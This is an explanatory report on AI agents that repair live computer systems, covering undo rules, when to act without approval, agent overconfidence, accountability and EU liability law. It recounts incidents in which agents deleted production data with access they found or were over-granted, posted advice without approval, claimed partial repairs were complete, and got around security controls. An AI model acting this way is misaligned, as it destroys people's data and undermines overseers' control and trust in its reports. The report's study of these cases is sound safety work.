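Finally, Google's engineers have a "Red Button" that can pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones or withdraw permission to act alone across the company. Stopping an action does not reverse it. If an engineer pressed the button halfway through the payment rollback, some copies would run version 41 and the rest version 42, and someone would have to decide what to do next.

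### How Stratus undoes a failed repair

Stratus, the research agent with the highest repair rate in Clark and colleagues' tests, must undo any repair attempt that leaves the system worse than before. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) define this rule precisely in *STRATUS* and call it transactional no-regression.

The agents that detect and diagnose faults can only read data. A third agent makes repairs, and a fourth reverses them. To judge whether the system has got worse, Stratus uses a severity score:

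severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service commitments + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights *w* are positive, and a complete outage has infinite severity. Stratus records the state of the system, runs a sequence of commands and recalculates the severity. It keeps the changes if severity is the same or lower. Otherwise it restores the recorded state.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a repair installs a faulty version of a program. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30, so Stratus undoes the repair and severity returns to 15. In another, moving work off a machine raises severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, and Stratus keeps the change. The rule has to allow a temporary rise because many good repairs cause one.

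Each attempt ends with severity no higher than when it began, so severity between attempts can't exceed its level at the start of the incident. During an attempt, severity can rise without limit, and customers experience that rise even if Stratus later reverses it. The severity score also omits harm that triggers no alert, such as a lost order.

#### What the guarantee assumes

The proof needs three assumptions:

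- **A single writer.** Only one agent may change the system at a time. Stratus enforces this among its own agents, but a company would also have to control engineers, release software and automatic scaling. In the AWS outage of October 2025, two programs applying plans at the same time produced the empty address record.
- **Faithful undo.** Reversing a repair must restore the earlier state exactly. Stratus saves the state of each resource before changing it and restores them in reverse order. This suits Kubernetes, which can return a resource to a recorded configuration. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that data inside applications and effects on outside systems are harder to restore.
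- **Bounded risk.** An attempt may contain at most 20 commands. This limits its length and complexity, but a single command can still cause an outage.

#### Results

Stratus, an agent that can undo a failed repair and try again, solved 9 of the 13 repair problems (69%) in AIOpsLab, which uses live demonstration applications. It ran on GPT-4o, and the next best agent solved 46%. Stratus solved only two problems when Chen and colleagues limited it to one attempt, and three when it could retry but not undo its failures. Failed repairs apparently left the system in a state where later attempts could rarely succeed.

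Stratus also solved 9 of 18 problems (50%) in ITBench, compared with 9.2% for that test's own agent. Removing the undo feature made no difference in that test, because restarts alone cleared eight of the problems. The evidence that undo helps therefore comes mainly from 13 problems and an old model.

The retries also take time. Stratus averaged nearly 14 minutes per AIOpsLab problem, against less than four for the next best agent.

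#### Actions that nobody can undo

Stratus rejects destructive actions that it can't reverse, such as deleting a whole section of a Kubernetes system. It replaces some others with safer versions, such as moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues admit that their rules may not catch every destructive command.

A tool has to prepare a way to reverse an action before running it. After a command deletes a database, the information needed to rebuild it may be gone. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that share a system, therefore divides each tool into a part that first saves what a reversal would need, a part that then makes the change, and a script that can restore the earlier state. Sending an email or making a payment has no such script, so CoAgent delays these actions until the agents ahead in the queue have committed their work.

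Fixing the payment incident requires rolling back to version 41 and resubmitting the 36,000 queued payments. Engineers can reverse the rollback by reinstalling version 42. But if some of the payments had already gone through, resubmitting them would charge customers twice. Refunds would compensate those customers but wouldn't undo the double charge. The shop could reasonably let a tool perform the rollback alone but require approval before it resubmits the payments.

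### When acting alone is cheaper

A simple calculation compares acting at once with waiting for approval. It uses five quantities:

- *D* is the cost of the outage per minute.
- *t* is the number of minutes the review takes.
- *p* is the chance that the proposed action is right.
- *q* is the share of wrong actions that a reviewer would catch.
- *H* is the harm a wrong action does.

If the tool acts alone, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *H*. With a review, the company pays for the delay and still suffers the mistakes that the reviewer misses:

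*D* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*) × *H*

Subtracting the harm common to both options leaves the rule. Acting alone is cheaper when:

*D* × *t* > (1 − *p*) × *q* × *H*

The left side is the cost of the delay, and the right side is the harm the review prevents. Suppose an outage costs $1,000 a minute, a review takes ten minutes, the tool is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer catches half its errors.

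| Harm of a wrong action | Expected cost, acting alone | Expected cost, with review |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| $1 million | $100,000 | $60,000 |

The two options cost the same when a wrong action does $200,000 of harm. At $1 million, the tool would have to be right more than 98% of the time for acting alone to be cheaper.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a similar rule, in which a model should act when its chance of being right exceeds:

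1 − (cost of asking a person ÷ cost of an error)

This matches the rule above if the reviewer catches every error. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) traces the approach to Chow's 1970 rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. Later work on "learning to defer" also accounts for the human expert's errors, as *q* does here.

A poor reviewer makes letting the tool act alone look better. If the reviewer in the $1 million case caught only 5% of errors, the review would prevent $5,000 of expected harm but cost $10,000 in delay. That would be a reason to improve the review or restrict the tool, because the tool acting alone would still cause $100,000 of expected harm per action.

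#### What the rule leaves out

The rule covers only two options. In the payment incident, if the owners know that a restart is safe, the tool could do the restart alone, and the delay while someone reviews the rollback would then do little harm. Dai and colleagues' system can also wait for more evidence or do nothing.

A single figure for *H* hides the worst cases. A 1% chance of a $50 million loss has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $500,000, but a small company might survive only the second. Rare disasters are also hard to estimate from past incidents. If many services use the same tool, one mistake could affect all of them at once.

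The values of *p* and *q* also vary with the kind of fault, so averages can mislead. An attacker can make a usually reliable tool wrong by planting a false explanation.

The rule also omits two factors. Reviewers reject some good repairs, which strengthens the case for letting the tool act alone, but reviewing gives engineers practice, which weakens it.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when there isn't enough time for a review, the choice is between automation within strict bounds and no automation. It treats reversibility as the most important criterion, because a reversible error causes a temporary setback rather than lasting harm.

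### Where the probability should come from

Asking the tool how confident it is would be the easiest way to obtain *p*. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 difficult coding tasks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of them, but when it reviewed the finished work, it predicted a 77% success rate on average. GPT-5.2 Codex solved 35% and predicted 73%.

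An error this large can change whether a tool should act alone. In the example above, if a wrong action does $50,000 of harm, acting alone is cheaper when *p* exceeds 60%. A tool that estimated *p* at 77% would act alone, even though review would be cheaper at its true rate of 22%. Both rates come from coding tasks, so the gap may differ for repairs to live systems.

Asking the reviewing model to look for bugs made it less overconfident. But GPT-5.2 Codex became less confident in right and wrong answers about equally, so its confidence was no better a guide to which answers to trust. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that agents' stated confidence can help rank cases but needs correction before it is used as a probability. Senja and colleagues dropped the model's own score from ARGUS because it varied between runs of the same incident.

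Models also differ in how accurate a prediction must be before they act on it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions that depended on a prediction, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and told them how accurate the prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini became more likely to act than to ask at about 53% accuracy, and the smaller GPT-5-nano at about 91%. A company that changed models could therefore unintentionally change how often its tool acts alone.

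Telling GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as asking, and giving it more time to reason, raised its share of correct decisions from 65% to 87%. After training on the explicit calculation, another model chose correctly almost every time when it was given the accuracy figure. Without that figure, it made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. Ordinary software can do this calculation, so the hard part is measuring the accuracy.

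#### Earning permission from a record

A tool's record on one kind of repair gives a better estimate of *p*, but it takes a long time to build. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) proposes letting an agent act alone only after an unbroken run of approvals, with any rejection resetting the count. Under its assumptions, the agent would need 202 approvals on average before it could edit documentation alone and 965 before it could change business logic alone.

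A company would need to see 149 correct repairs in a row to be 95% confident that a tool is right more than 98% of the time, as the $1 million example requires. A tool that is right 99% of the time would need about 347 reviewed repairs, on average, to produce such a run, which would take nearly six years at five incidents a month. Combining records from similar services would be faster but might hide a service on which the tool does badly.

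Approvals are also weak evidence if reviewers approve almost everything. Google instead compares its agents' choices with repairs that human experts have verified. An agent first needs approval before it acts, and it gains permission to act alone only in specific, bounded scenarios where its success is statistically significant.

The company should be able to withdraw that permission. Under *The CASE Framework* (2026), an agent's authority shrinks as its mistakes use up an agreed allowance. Zhao and colleagues recommend returning a tool to read-only trials when its telemetry or the tools it uses change substantially, because its earlier record may no longer apply.

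### Should an agent respond first?

*On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Tane, 2026) argues that AI agents should take over the first response to alerts. Tane says engineers set alert thresholds high because human attention is scarce and waking someone is disruptive. An agent could investigate thousands of irregularities too minor to wake anyone for. It would fix what it could and page an engineer only for something new, with the evidence ready. Tane also argues that agents now write code faster than people can work out what that code has broken.

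Tane is building a company on this idea but proposes starting with a modest trial. A team would give an agent read-only access, assign it the team's noisiest alert and compare its conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks. Most fixes would then arrive as code changes for a person to accept or reject. The trial could show that an agent can dismiss false alarms, but testing it on a noisy alert would reveal little about how it handles a rare outage.

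Anthropic uses Claude as a first responder when its software tests and releases fail. Claude checks each alert against written rules and decides whether to page an engineer or wait until morning. An agent in this role can prolong an outage by waiting when it should have paged someone, even if it isn't allowed to repair anything.

Lorin Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects agents to handle many incidents but is concerned about the ones they can't. A controller has to be complex to deal with many different situations, but this complexity makes its behaviour harder for people to predict. Hochstein cites the Air France 447 and Boeing 737 MAX crashes as cases where unexpected behaviour by complex control systems contributed to disaster.

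In Hochstein's scenario, when the agents meet an unfamiliar fault, they try several repairs instead of calling for help, and make things worse. The engineers who eventually join have to understand the original fault and everything the agents have changed, perhaps while the agents are still making changes. Better models might not help, because their behaviour could become more complex without becoming more human. Hochstein points to OpenAI's agents, which got around security controls in ways that no reasonable colleague would have.

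The two disagree mainly about whether an agent will recognise when to stop. The evidence so far supports Hochstein on this point. In Fu and colleagues' tests, agents that had made only part of a repair usually said it was complete, and Kaddour and colleagues found similar overconfidence. But Hochstein's scenario is a prediction and doesn't show that agents would do worse than tired engineers on ordinary faults.

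In this scenario, an emergency stop would end the conflict between engineers and agents, and a record of every action would help the engineers understand what had changed. A company could also limit how many repairs an agent may try before it has to page someone. Stratus allows nine retries, which is useful on a test system but seems far too many for a live one. Paging an engineer after the first failed repair would wake people more often, but they would join an incident in which the agent had intervened only once.

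## When a fix goes wrong, who is held responsible inside the organisation?

Amazon and Meta both pointed to their own engineers after AI tools contributed to publicised failures in 2025 and 2026. The engineers played a part, but so did access settings, outdated internal pages and missing second checks, which the engineers may not have controlled. A company can assign responsibility more fairly if it decides in advance who answers for each of these and records what an engineer could see when approving a repair.

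### When the tool made the change

In December 2025, engineers at AWS let the coding tool Kiro make changes to a live system. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that a 13-hour interruption followed. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's explanation: AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave the tools the same permissions, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

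Amazon disputes much of this. It says the interruption was brief, was limited to one region and affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. It blames "user error", specifically a role with the wrong access settings. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default. That doesn't establish whether the engineer approved the deletion or had changed the default. The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving Amazon's Q Developer tool, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

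PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a mismatched credential. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups in the same volume.

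Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and Crane says the company did not know the token could also delete data. Crane blames Cursor for not enforcing its advertised safeguards, and Railway for accepting the deletion without asking for confirmation. Railway's spokesperson blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a full-permission token (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*). The Australian Computer Society reports that some social media users blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. Crane replied that the agent had found the access itself.

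In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway engineer Abdelwahab concedes more than the spokesperson did. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to cancel the deletion, but the route the agent used deleted it immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that route and recovered the data. The two sides still disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab says customers could limit a token to one project or environment, but admits that the steps for creating a token did not make this obvious.

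Alexey Grigorev, whose online-course site lost its database in a similar way, accepted the blame. Nolan (2026) explains in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that a setup mistake on a new laptop left the automation unable to tell the live system from duplicates. Claude Code was supposed to clean up the duplicates but erased the live system instead. AWS helped restore the data. Grigorev wrote that letting the agent both make and execute the changes had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion. According to Chandler, Grigorev later added extra backups, daily restore tests and protection against deletion, none of which changed the agent.

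### When a person followed the tool's advice

Amazon's retail website had several outages in early March 2026. Amazon says only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. But Amazon says "the cause was unrelated to AI", and that its systems let an engineering team's error affect more than it should have.

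Press reports based on internal documents suggest a larger role for AI. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a document for a meeting about the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon's Q tool helped to trigger an outage on 2 March that caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. If only one outage involved AI, the 2 March outage was presumably the one with the outdated wiki, though neither Amazon nor NDTV makes that connection. A much larger outage on 5 March followed a change that somebody released without the formal approval process.

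Accounts of Amazon's response conflict too. Fortune (2026) repeated a report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by less senior colleagues. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. According to NDTV, a 90-day programme requires two reviewers for changes to about 335 critical systems. Amazon's denial and NDTV's report could both be accurate if the programme covers all changes to those systems, whether or not AI was used.

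Meta had a similar case in March 2026, when an engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that the agent posted its answer on a company forum without the engineer's approval. The advice was wrong, and after an employee followed it, Meta staff had unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours. Meta's spokesperson said the employee knew the answer came from a bot, and that the incident would not have happened if the employee had "known better, or did other checks".

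A person made the change that exposed the data at Meta, although The Information, which first reported the incident, called the agent "rogue". The agent did overstep by posting the answer, but the person had a chance to test the advice before acting on it. Nobody at PocketOS had that chance during the nine seconds the deletion took.

### Is it fair to call these cases user error?

Amazon is right that permissions matter. An agent can't delete something it has no access to, and people decide what access it gets. A careless engineer or a faulty script with the same permissions could also have deleted the AWS environment. Blaming the AI can also be an excuse. An August 2026 article in Fortune argues that human responsibility for what companies build dissipates if the public believes agents act autonomously. For example, Railway's phrase "rogue customer AI" draws attention away from Railway's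 decision to allow instant deletion.

Amazon may be right that the root causes were the overly broad role in one case and the outdated wiki in the other. But "user error" suggests that the person at the keyboard made the mistake, and somebody else may have configured the role or failed to update the wiki.

Amazon also says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. But a script with too much access still does only what its author wrote, whereas an agent with the same access may delete something in an attempt to solve an unrelated problem. A permission that was harmless for years can therefore become dangerous when a company gives it to an agent. According to The Decoder, Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Its statements give no error rates and don't address whether mistakes made with AI tools are worse.

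Engineers generally expect designers to allow for foreseeable misuse, meaning mistakes that people are likely to make even when told not to. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Ji and colleagues, who tested how often agents exceed vague instructions, list earlier destructive actions by several companies' agents. Approval fatigue is also foreseeable, since the evidence shows that people approve requests without reading them closely.

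Time pressure makes this more likely. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". Roytburg reports that Amazon was pushing its engineers to adopt AI tools while it cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October and January. This doesn't prove that haste caused any particular outage, but managers who set a pace that leaves no time for checks share responsibility for the checks that engineers skip.

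After the Kiro incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, a change that affects every engineer. This suggests that Amazon saw something to fix besides one user's mistake, though it doesn't prove that Amazon was negligent to lack the safeguard before.

### When the nearest person absorbs the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming the person protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash.

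*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a 2018 crash in which an Uber automated driving system failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and the car killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on crisis-management technology, warns that requiring a human in the loop can create crumple zones when the human's approval is only a rubber stamp. Its example is an operator who takes the blame for approving a triage category they had no means to check.

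An on-call engineer could end up in the same position. Suppose the engineer spent six minutes reviewing the proposed payment rollback and approved it, and the rollback then broke the nightly accounting program, which was missing from the tool's map of dependencies. The company could truthfully say that the engineer approved the change, but the engineer had no practical way to know that it would break accounting.

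However, the idea does not excuse every operator. Grigorev chose to let the agent run without checks, and the Meta engineer knew that the advice came from a bot. If approvers were never held responsible, they would have even less reason to read what they approve.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that the people who answer for an outcome need both discretion and an aversion to punishment, and that people in a crumple zone have only the aversion. An approving engineer would have discretion if they had enough time and evidence to judge the repair and could refuse it without getting into trouble.

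A poorly designed approval screen can take away that discretion without anyone noticing. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied people overseeing an AI system whose software offered them six, four, two or only one possible intervention. Participants with fewer options did not hold the AI or its developer more responsible than those with more options did. Likewise, an engineer whose screen offers only one repair may not think the screen's designer shares the responsibility.

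### Can a failure leave nobody responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the opposite problem in 2004 and called it the responsibility gap. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because the maker or operator can predict and control what it does. If a machine learns, it may behave in ways that neither could have predicted. Matthias argued that it would then be unfair to hold either of them responsible, which leaves nobody. The Kiro case seems to fit, since apparently nobody at AWS told the agent to delete the environment.

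Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later divided this problem into four gaps, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* summarises. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. In moral and public accountability gaps, nobody can explain why the harm happened. In an active responsibility gap, nobody is in a position to prevent the harm. The distinction is useful to a company because most of these gaps have practical remedies. Even if nobody deserves blame for a wrong repair, the company can keep records that explain it and make somebody responsible for preventing the next one.

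One reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for an action without predicting it exactly. Nobody could have known that Kiro would delete that environment on that day, but people could have predicted that an agent with permission to delete things might delete the wrong one. Whoever granted the permission can answer for taking that risk.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* argues that public bureaucracies can and should assign all responsibility for their results to people, including results that AI helped to produce. Supply chains, vendors' systems and consultants' work also blur responsibility, and organisations have to assign it in those cases too. A software company could apply the same principle, though assigning responsibility fairly is harder than just assigning it.

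Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies or agents contribute to the harm. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) points out that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads among their owners, users and designers and is hard to trace. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility can become so diffuse that it loses its force. In the PocketOS case, for example, Crane's company stored the token, Cursor's agent used it, and Railway's system carried out the deletion immediately. Any of the three companies might have prevented the loss, but each could blame another.

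### Dividing the duties in advance

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes accountability matrices that trace the actions of a swarm of machines back to interface engineers, operators, commanders and organisations. A similar division for a repair tool could look like this:

| Role | Duty before anything goes wrong | Answers afterwards for |
|---|---|---|
| Approving engineer | Check the target, the evidence and how to reverse the repair, and refuse if this isn't possible | Overlooking a problem that the proposal made visible |
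| Service owner | Decide which repairs the tool may make, and keep runbooks, dependency maps and backups current | Outdated guidance, or a backup that does not work |
| Person who grants permissions | Give the agent only the access it needs, and remove old tokens | Access that went beyond the task |
| Tool's owner | Test the tool on the company's own faults, set safe defaults and tell users about its weaknesses | Known weaknesses that users did not hear about |
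| Management | Set the tool's authority, staffing levels and the pace of work | Risks it accepted, and pressure that left no time for review |

In this section, "the tool's owner" means the team that runs the tool inside the company. The next section covers what the outside supplier may legally owe.

For such a division of responsibility to work, each duty needs one named person, because a duty that belongs to a whole department is easy to neglect. That person also needs the power to carry it out. For example, an engineer who approves fixes but can't see the agent's permissions shouldn't have to answer for those permissions.

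In the accounting example, the owner of the payment service, whose dependency map was incomplete, would bear most of the responsibility. The team that owns the tool would share it if they knew the map could be incomplete and didn't warn anyone. The engineer would be responsible only if the proposal listed the accounting program and the engineer overlooked it.

How responsibility is divided also depends on what the tool is allowed to do. When a tool only gives advice, the engineer chooses and makes the change, so has a greater duty to test it. The service owner still has to keep the tool's sources current, as the Amazon outage involving an outdated wiki suggests. Under bounded automatic action, nobody approves individual repairs, so the approver's duty passes to whoever decided in advance which repairs the tool could make alone.

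*Agents of Chaos* recommends that companies state what human oversight exists, what it can and can't achieve, and which failures remain possible. For the payment service, management might write that the on-call engineer checks the target and the reason for a rollback but can't check every program that uses the database. This makes clear that the engineer's approval doesn't guarantee a safe rollback, so somebody has to accept the remaining risk or pay to reduce it.

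In a company as small as PocketOS, the founder may hold all five roles, so dividing the duties can't spread the responsibility. The founder can still use the list as a checklist before connecting an agent to a live system.

### Reviewing a failure without punishing people

Many software companies hold blameless reviews after serious incidents. The people involved describe what they saw, what they believed and why their actions made sense at the time, and the company does not punish them for honest mistakes. The group then looks for conditions that could be changed. Engineers who expect punishment have a reason to hide or play down what they did, and the company loses information it needs to prevent a repeat.

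Amazon says it has used a process like this, called Correction of Error, for more than two decades, and that it reviews incidents even when customers notice nothing. According to The Stack, only about one review a year becomes a full public account.

A review can hold people answerable without punishing them. After the accounting failure, nobody would lose pay or a job over the first mistake, but the engineer would have to explain the approval in detail, including any warning that went unread. The payment service's owner would have to add the accounting program to the dependency map by an agreed date. If the date passed and the same failure happened again, the manager who let the work slip would have to explain why.

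Conduct such as sabotage or lying about what happened belongs in a separate disciplinary process. Skipping a safeguard is harder to judge. If the change behind Amazon's 5 March outage did bypass the approval process, a good review would find out how many other changes had bypassed it that month. If many had, punishing one engineer would not end the habit of skipping approval.

"User error" is a poor conclusion for a blameless review because it doesn't explain what allowed the person to make the error. In the Kiro case, reviewers would need to ask who set up the role, why it was so broad and why one engineer could use it without a second approval. Amazon probably asked such questions in its internal review, since peer review was among the results.

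A review can also go wrong if it avoids uncomfortable causes. Amazon reportedly deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes. If so, the people at the meeting may have lost a useful lead, but Amazon may equally have removed the reference because it was wrong. A review document that kept the original wording and the reason for rejecting it would let readers tell which happened.

An agent's account of its own actions is much less useful to reviewers than an interview with an engineer, and it is much weaker evidence than the record of the agent's commands. When Crane asked the Cursor agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote what Crane calls a confession, listing the rules it said it had broken. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that such explanations are made up after the fact and can't serve as evidence. This confession is also doubtful because the agent had not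 literally broken the main rule it quoted. That rule forbids destructive commands in git, a system for managing versions of code, unless the user asks for them, but the agent deleted the volume through Railway's interface.

### The record a review needs

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* recommends relying on records that the surrounding infrastructure captures while the agent works. For the payment rollback, a complete record could contain:

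| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence shown | Saved graphs of memory use in both data centres, the release history and the order counts, with the time of each query |
| Alternatives | More customers or a slow database, with the observation that ruled out each, and a restart, which would not have stopped the leak |
| Confidence | The tool's own estimate, and how often it has been right about memory leaks |
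| Proposal | Roll back ten named copies from version 42 to version 41, sent at 14:12 |
| Approver | The engineer's name, the approval at 14:18 and any changes or objections |
| Agent's identity | The agent's own account, the permission it used, the version of the model and the exact commands |
| Outcome | Payments normal at 14:24, queue empty at 14:30, accounting program failed at midnight |

The record has to contain the evidence as the engineer saw it. A link to a live graph may show something different a week later, or nothing if the company has deleted the old data. Reviewers need to know whether a warning was on the screen at 14:18, because that largely decides whether the engineer could have prevented the accounting failure.

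#### Alternatives and confidence

Most diagnostic tools keep little record of the explanations they rejected. Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *JustDiag!*, built one that does. It breaks each possible cause into claims that it can check, then marks the evidence on each claim as supporting, contradicting or insufficient. It ranks the causes by a simple score, added up over all the claims:

score = supporting assessments − contradicting assessments

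Suppose the tool assesses each claim in the payment case once. "Version 42 leaks memory" would score 2 if the tool confirmed that memory began to rise after the release but stayed flat where version 41 was still running. "There are more customers" would score −1 because the number of distinct orders had not changed. The score only ranks the causes and is not a probability. The tool also records unresolved conflicts and suggests what to check next, and it can end an investigation by reporting that it needs more evidence or has stalled.

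On 66 real incidents, the tool scored 57.7 for the quality of its final diagnosis and 50.5 for the quality of its reasoning, compared with 51.0 and 44.0 for a similar system that did not keep these records. The tool completed slightly fewer cases, 62 instead of 65, which Bi and colleagues consider a reasonable trade-off for not closing cases too early. It also took more than two minutes longer on average, which could matter during an outage.

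Much of this record is still the model's own account, so it could contain the same kind of invention as the Cursor agent's confession. Unlike the confession, it links each piece of evidence to a particular part of the telemetry, which a reviewer can look up. A separate log of the agent's queries would show whether it had retrieved that data.

#### Separate identities

When an agent uses an engineer's account, it is hard to tell afterwards who did what. If AWS's tools did share their users' permissions, as the Financial Times reported, an access log that recorded only the account would make it look as if the engineer had deleted the environment. Railway's system had a similar limitation. Abdelwahab says it carried out the agent's request just as it would have carried out a command from a person or an automatic release program.

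If the agent has its own account, as Google's agents do, the log lists it under its own name and the approver separately. The company can also withdraw the agent's access without locking out the engineer. The log should be somewhere the agent can't change or delete it. PocketOS stored its backups in the same volume as its database, and a log stored there would have been deleted with them.

#### Approvals and outcomes

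The record should include rejected proposals as well as approved ones. If an engineer refused a rollback that would have broken the accounting program, that refusal is evidence that the review works. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* argues that operators need real ways to challenge a system's output, and a written objection gives the tool's owner something to act on.

If managers use these records to rank engineers by how long they spend on each approval, engineers will learn to leave the window open longer, and the figure will no longer show how carefully they read. Engineers would have less reason to do this if companies used the records to find faults in the proposals and the screens instead.

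Someone also has to update the recorded outcome after the incident closes. If the record ended at 14:30, the payment rollback would count as a correct repair, and the company might later use it as evidence that the tool could safely act alone.

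## Who is liable in law?

The company that runs a service is usually the first to be held liable for a wrong repair, even when another firm's tool proposed it. How much it can recover from that firm depends mainly on their contract, which often caps the amount far below the loss. New EU rules also let private individuals claim directly from software makers for some kinds of harm, but exclude nearly all business losses. No court appears to have ruled on a wrong repair by an AI monitoring tool, so much of what follows is an interpretation of the rules.

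A fictional case helps show who could claim what. A company in the EU runs an online file-storage service and buys an AI monitoring tool from an outside vendor. One night the service runs short of disk space. The tool mistakes a live storage volume for an old copy and recommends deleting it, and the on-call engineer approves. The service goes down for six hours, and 2,000 customers permanently lose files. Some are individuals who stored family photographs, and others are businesses that stored accounting records.

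### What customers can claim from the company

The customers have a contract with the storage company and probably none with the vendor. The company broke its promise to keep their files, so their claim against it depends little on whether an employee, a script or an AI tool chose the deletion.

Business customers may still get very little, because many service contracts limit compensation for an outage to a credit against the monthly bill. If a business pays €50 a month and the contract allows a 25% credit, it gets €12.50, however much its accounts were worth.

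Private customers are better protected. Under EU consumer law, they can end the contract or pay less if a digital service does not work as promised, and courts can refuse to apply unfair terms. Accidentally deleting personal data can also breach the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, even if nobody stole anything. People can claim compensation for the harm unless the company proves that it was not responsible in any way, which would be hard to prove if its own engineer approved the deletion.

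### The new EU rules on defective software

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, gives individuals another claim, which requires neither a contract nor proof that anybody was careless. The injured person has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. The directive replaces a 1985 law and makes clear that software is a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet.

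It covers only certain losses:

| Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| An individual's family photographs | Yes, unless they can get them back at no cost |
| A freelancer's files, used for both work and private life | No |
| A business's accounts | No |
| A business's lost sales during the outage | No |
| A medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
| The storage company's own costs | No |

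Under the directive, people can claim for their own losses, but companies cannot, and financial loss alone does not count. Most outages would therefore give nobody a claim. In the payment incident described earlier, for example, customers waited for their payments and the shop may have lost sales, but no one was hurt or lost private data.

The rules on mixed use are stricter for data than for objects. A freelancer could claim for a damaged laptop used for both work and private life, but not for files used for both. The EU excluded those files to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

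Even a successful claim for the photographs might not be worth much. The directive covers material losses, such as an €800 bill from a data-recovery firm, but compensation for distress depends on national law.

#### Which tools the rules cover

The directive originally applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 law continued to cover those from before that date. Neither law covered products placed on the market that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

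EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new Product Liability Directive into national law. In June, many had made little progress, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. An individual generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until the country has put it into national law, so customers in a country that misses the deadline might have to rely on the older rules for a while.

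The AWS and Microsoft agents have been on sale since March 2026, so the new rules do not automatically cover them. But a substantial modification can make an existing product count as a new one. Where no specific safety rules define "substantial", the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

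Suppose the vendor's tool could only read data when it went on sale, and an update in January 2027 lets it delete storage volumes. That update could bring the tool under the new rules if the vendor had not assessed that possibility at the start, but a routine update would not.

#### Who counts as the maker

The vendor is the manufacturer of the monitoring tool. The storage company may also count as a manufacturer, because it supplies storage software to its customers. It could argue that it sells a service, and the directive does not cover services as such. However, software counts as a product even when a company supplies it as an online service, so the boundary between product and service is unclear.

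If the storage software is a product, the monitoring tool might be one of its components, since the definition of a component includes anything connected to a product. When a defective component makes a product defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either manufacturer, and the two firms must then divide it between themselves. It is also unclear whether a tool that repairs a service is a component of that service.

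Free, open-source tools are exempt if their developers supply them outside any commercial activity. But a company that builds such a tool into a commercial product is liable for the tool's defects.

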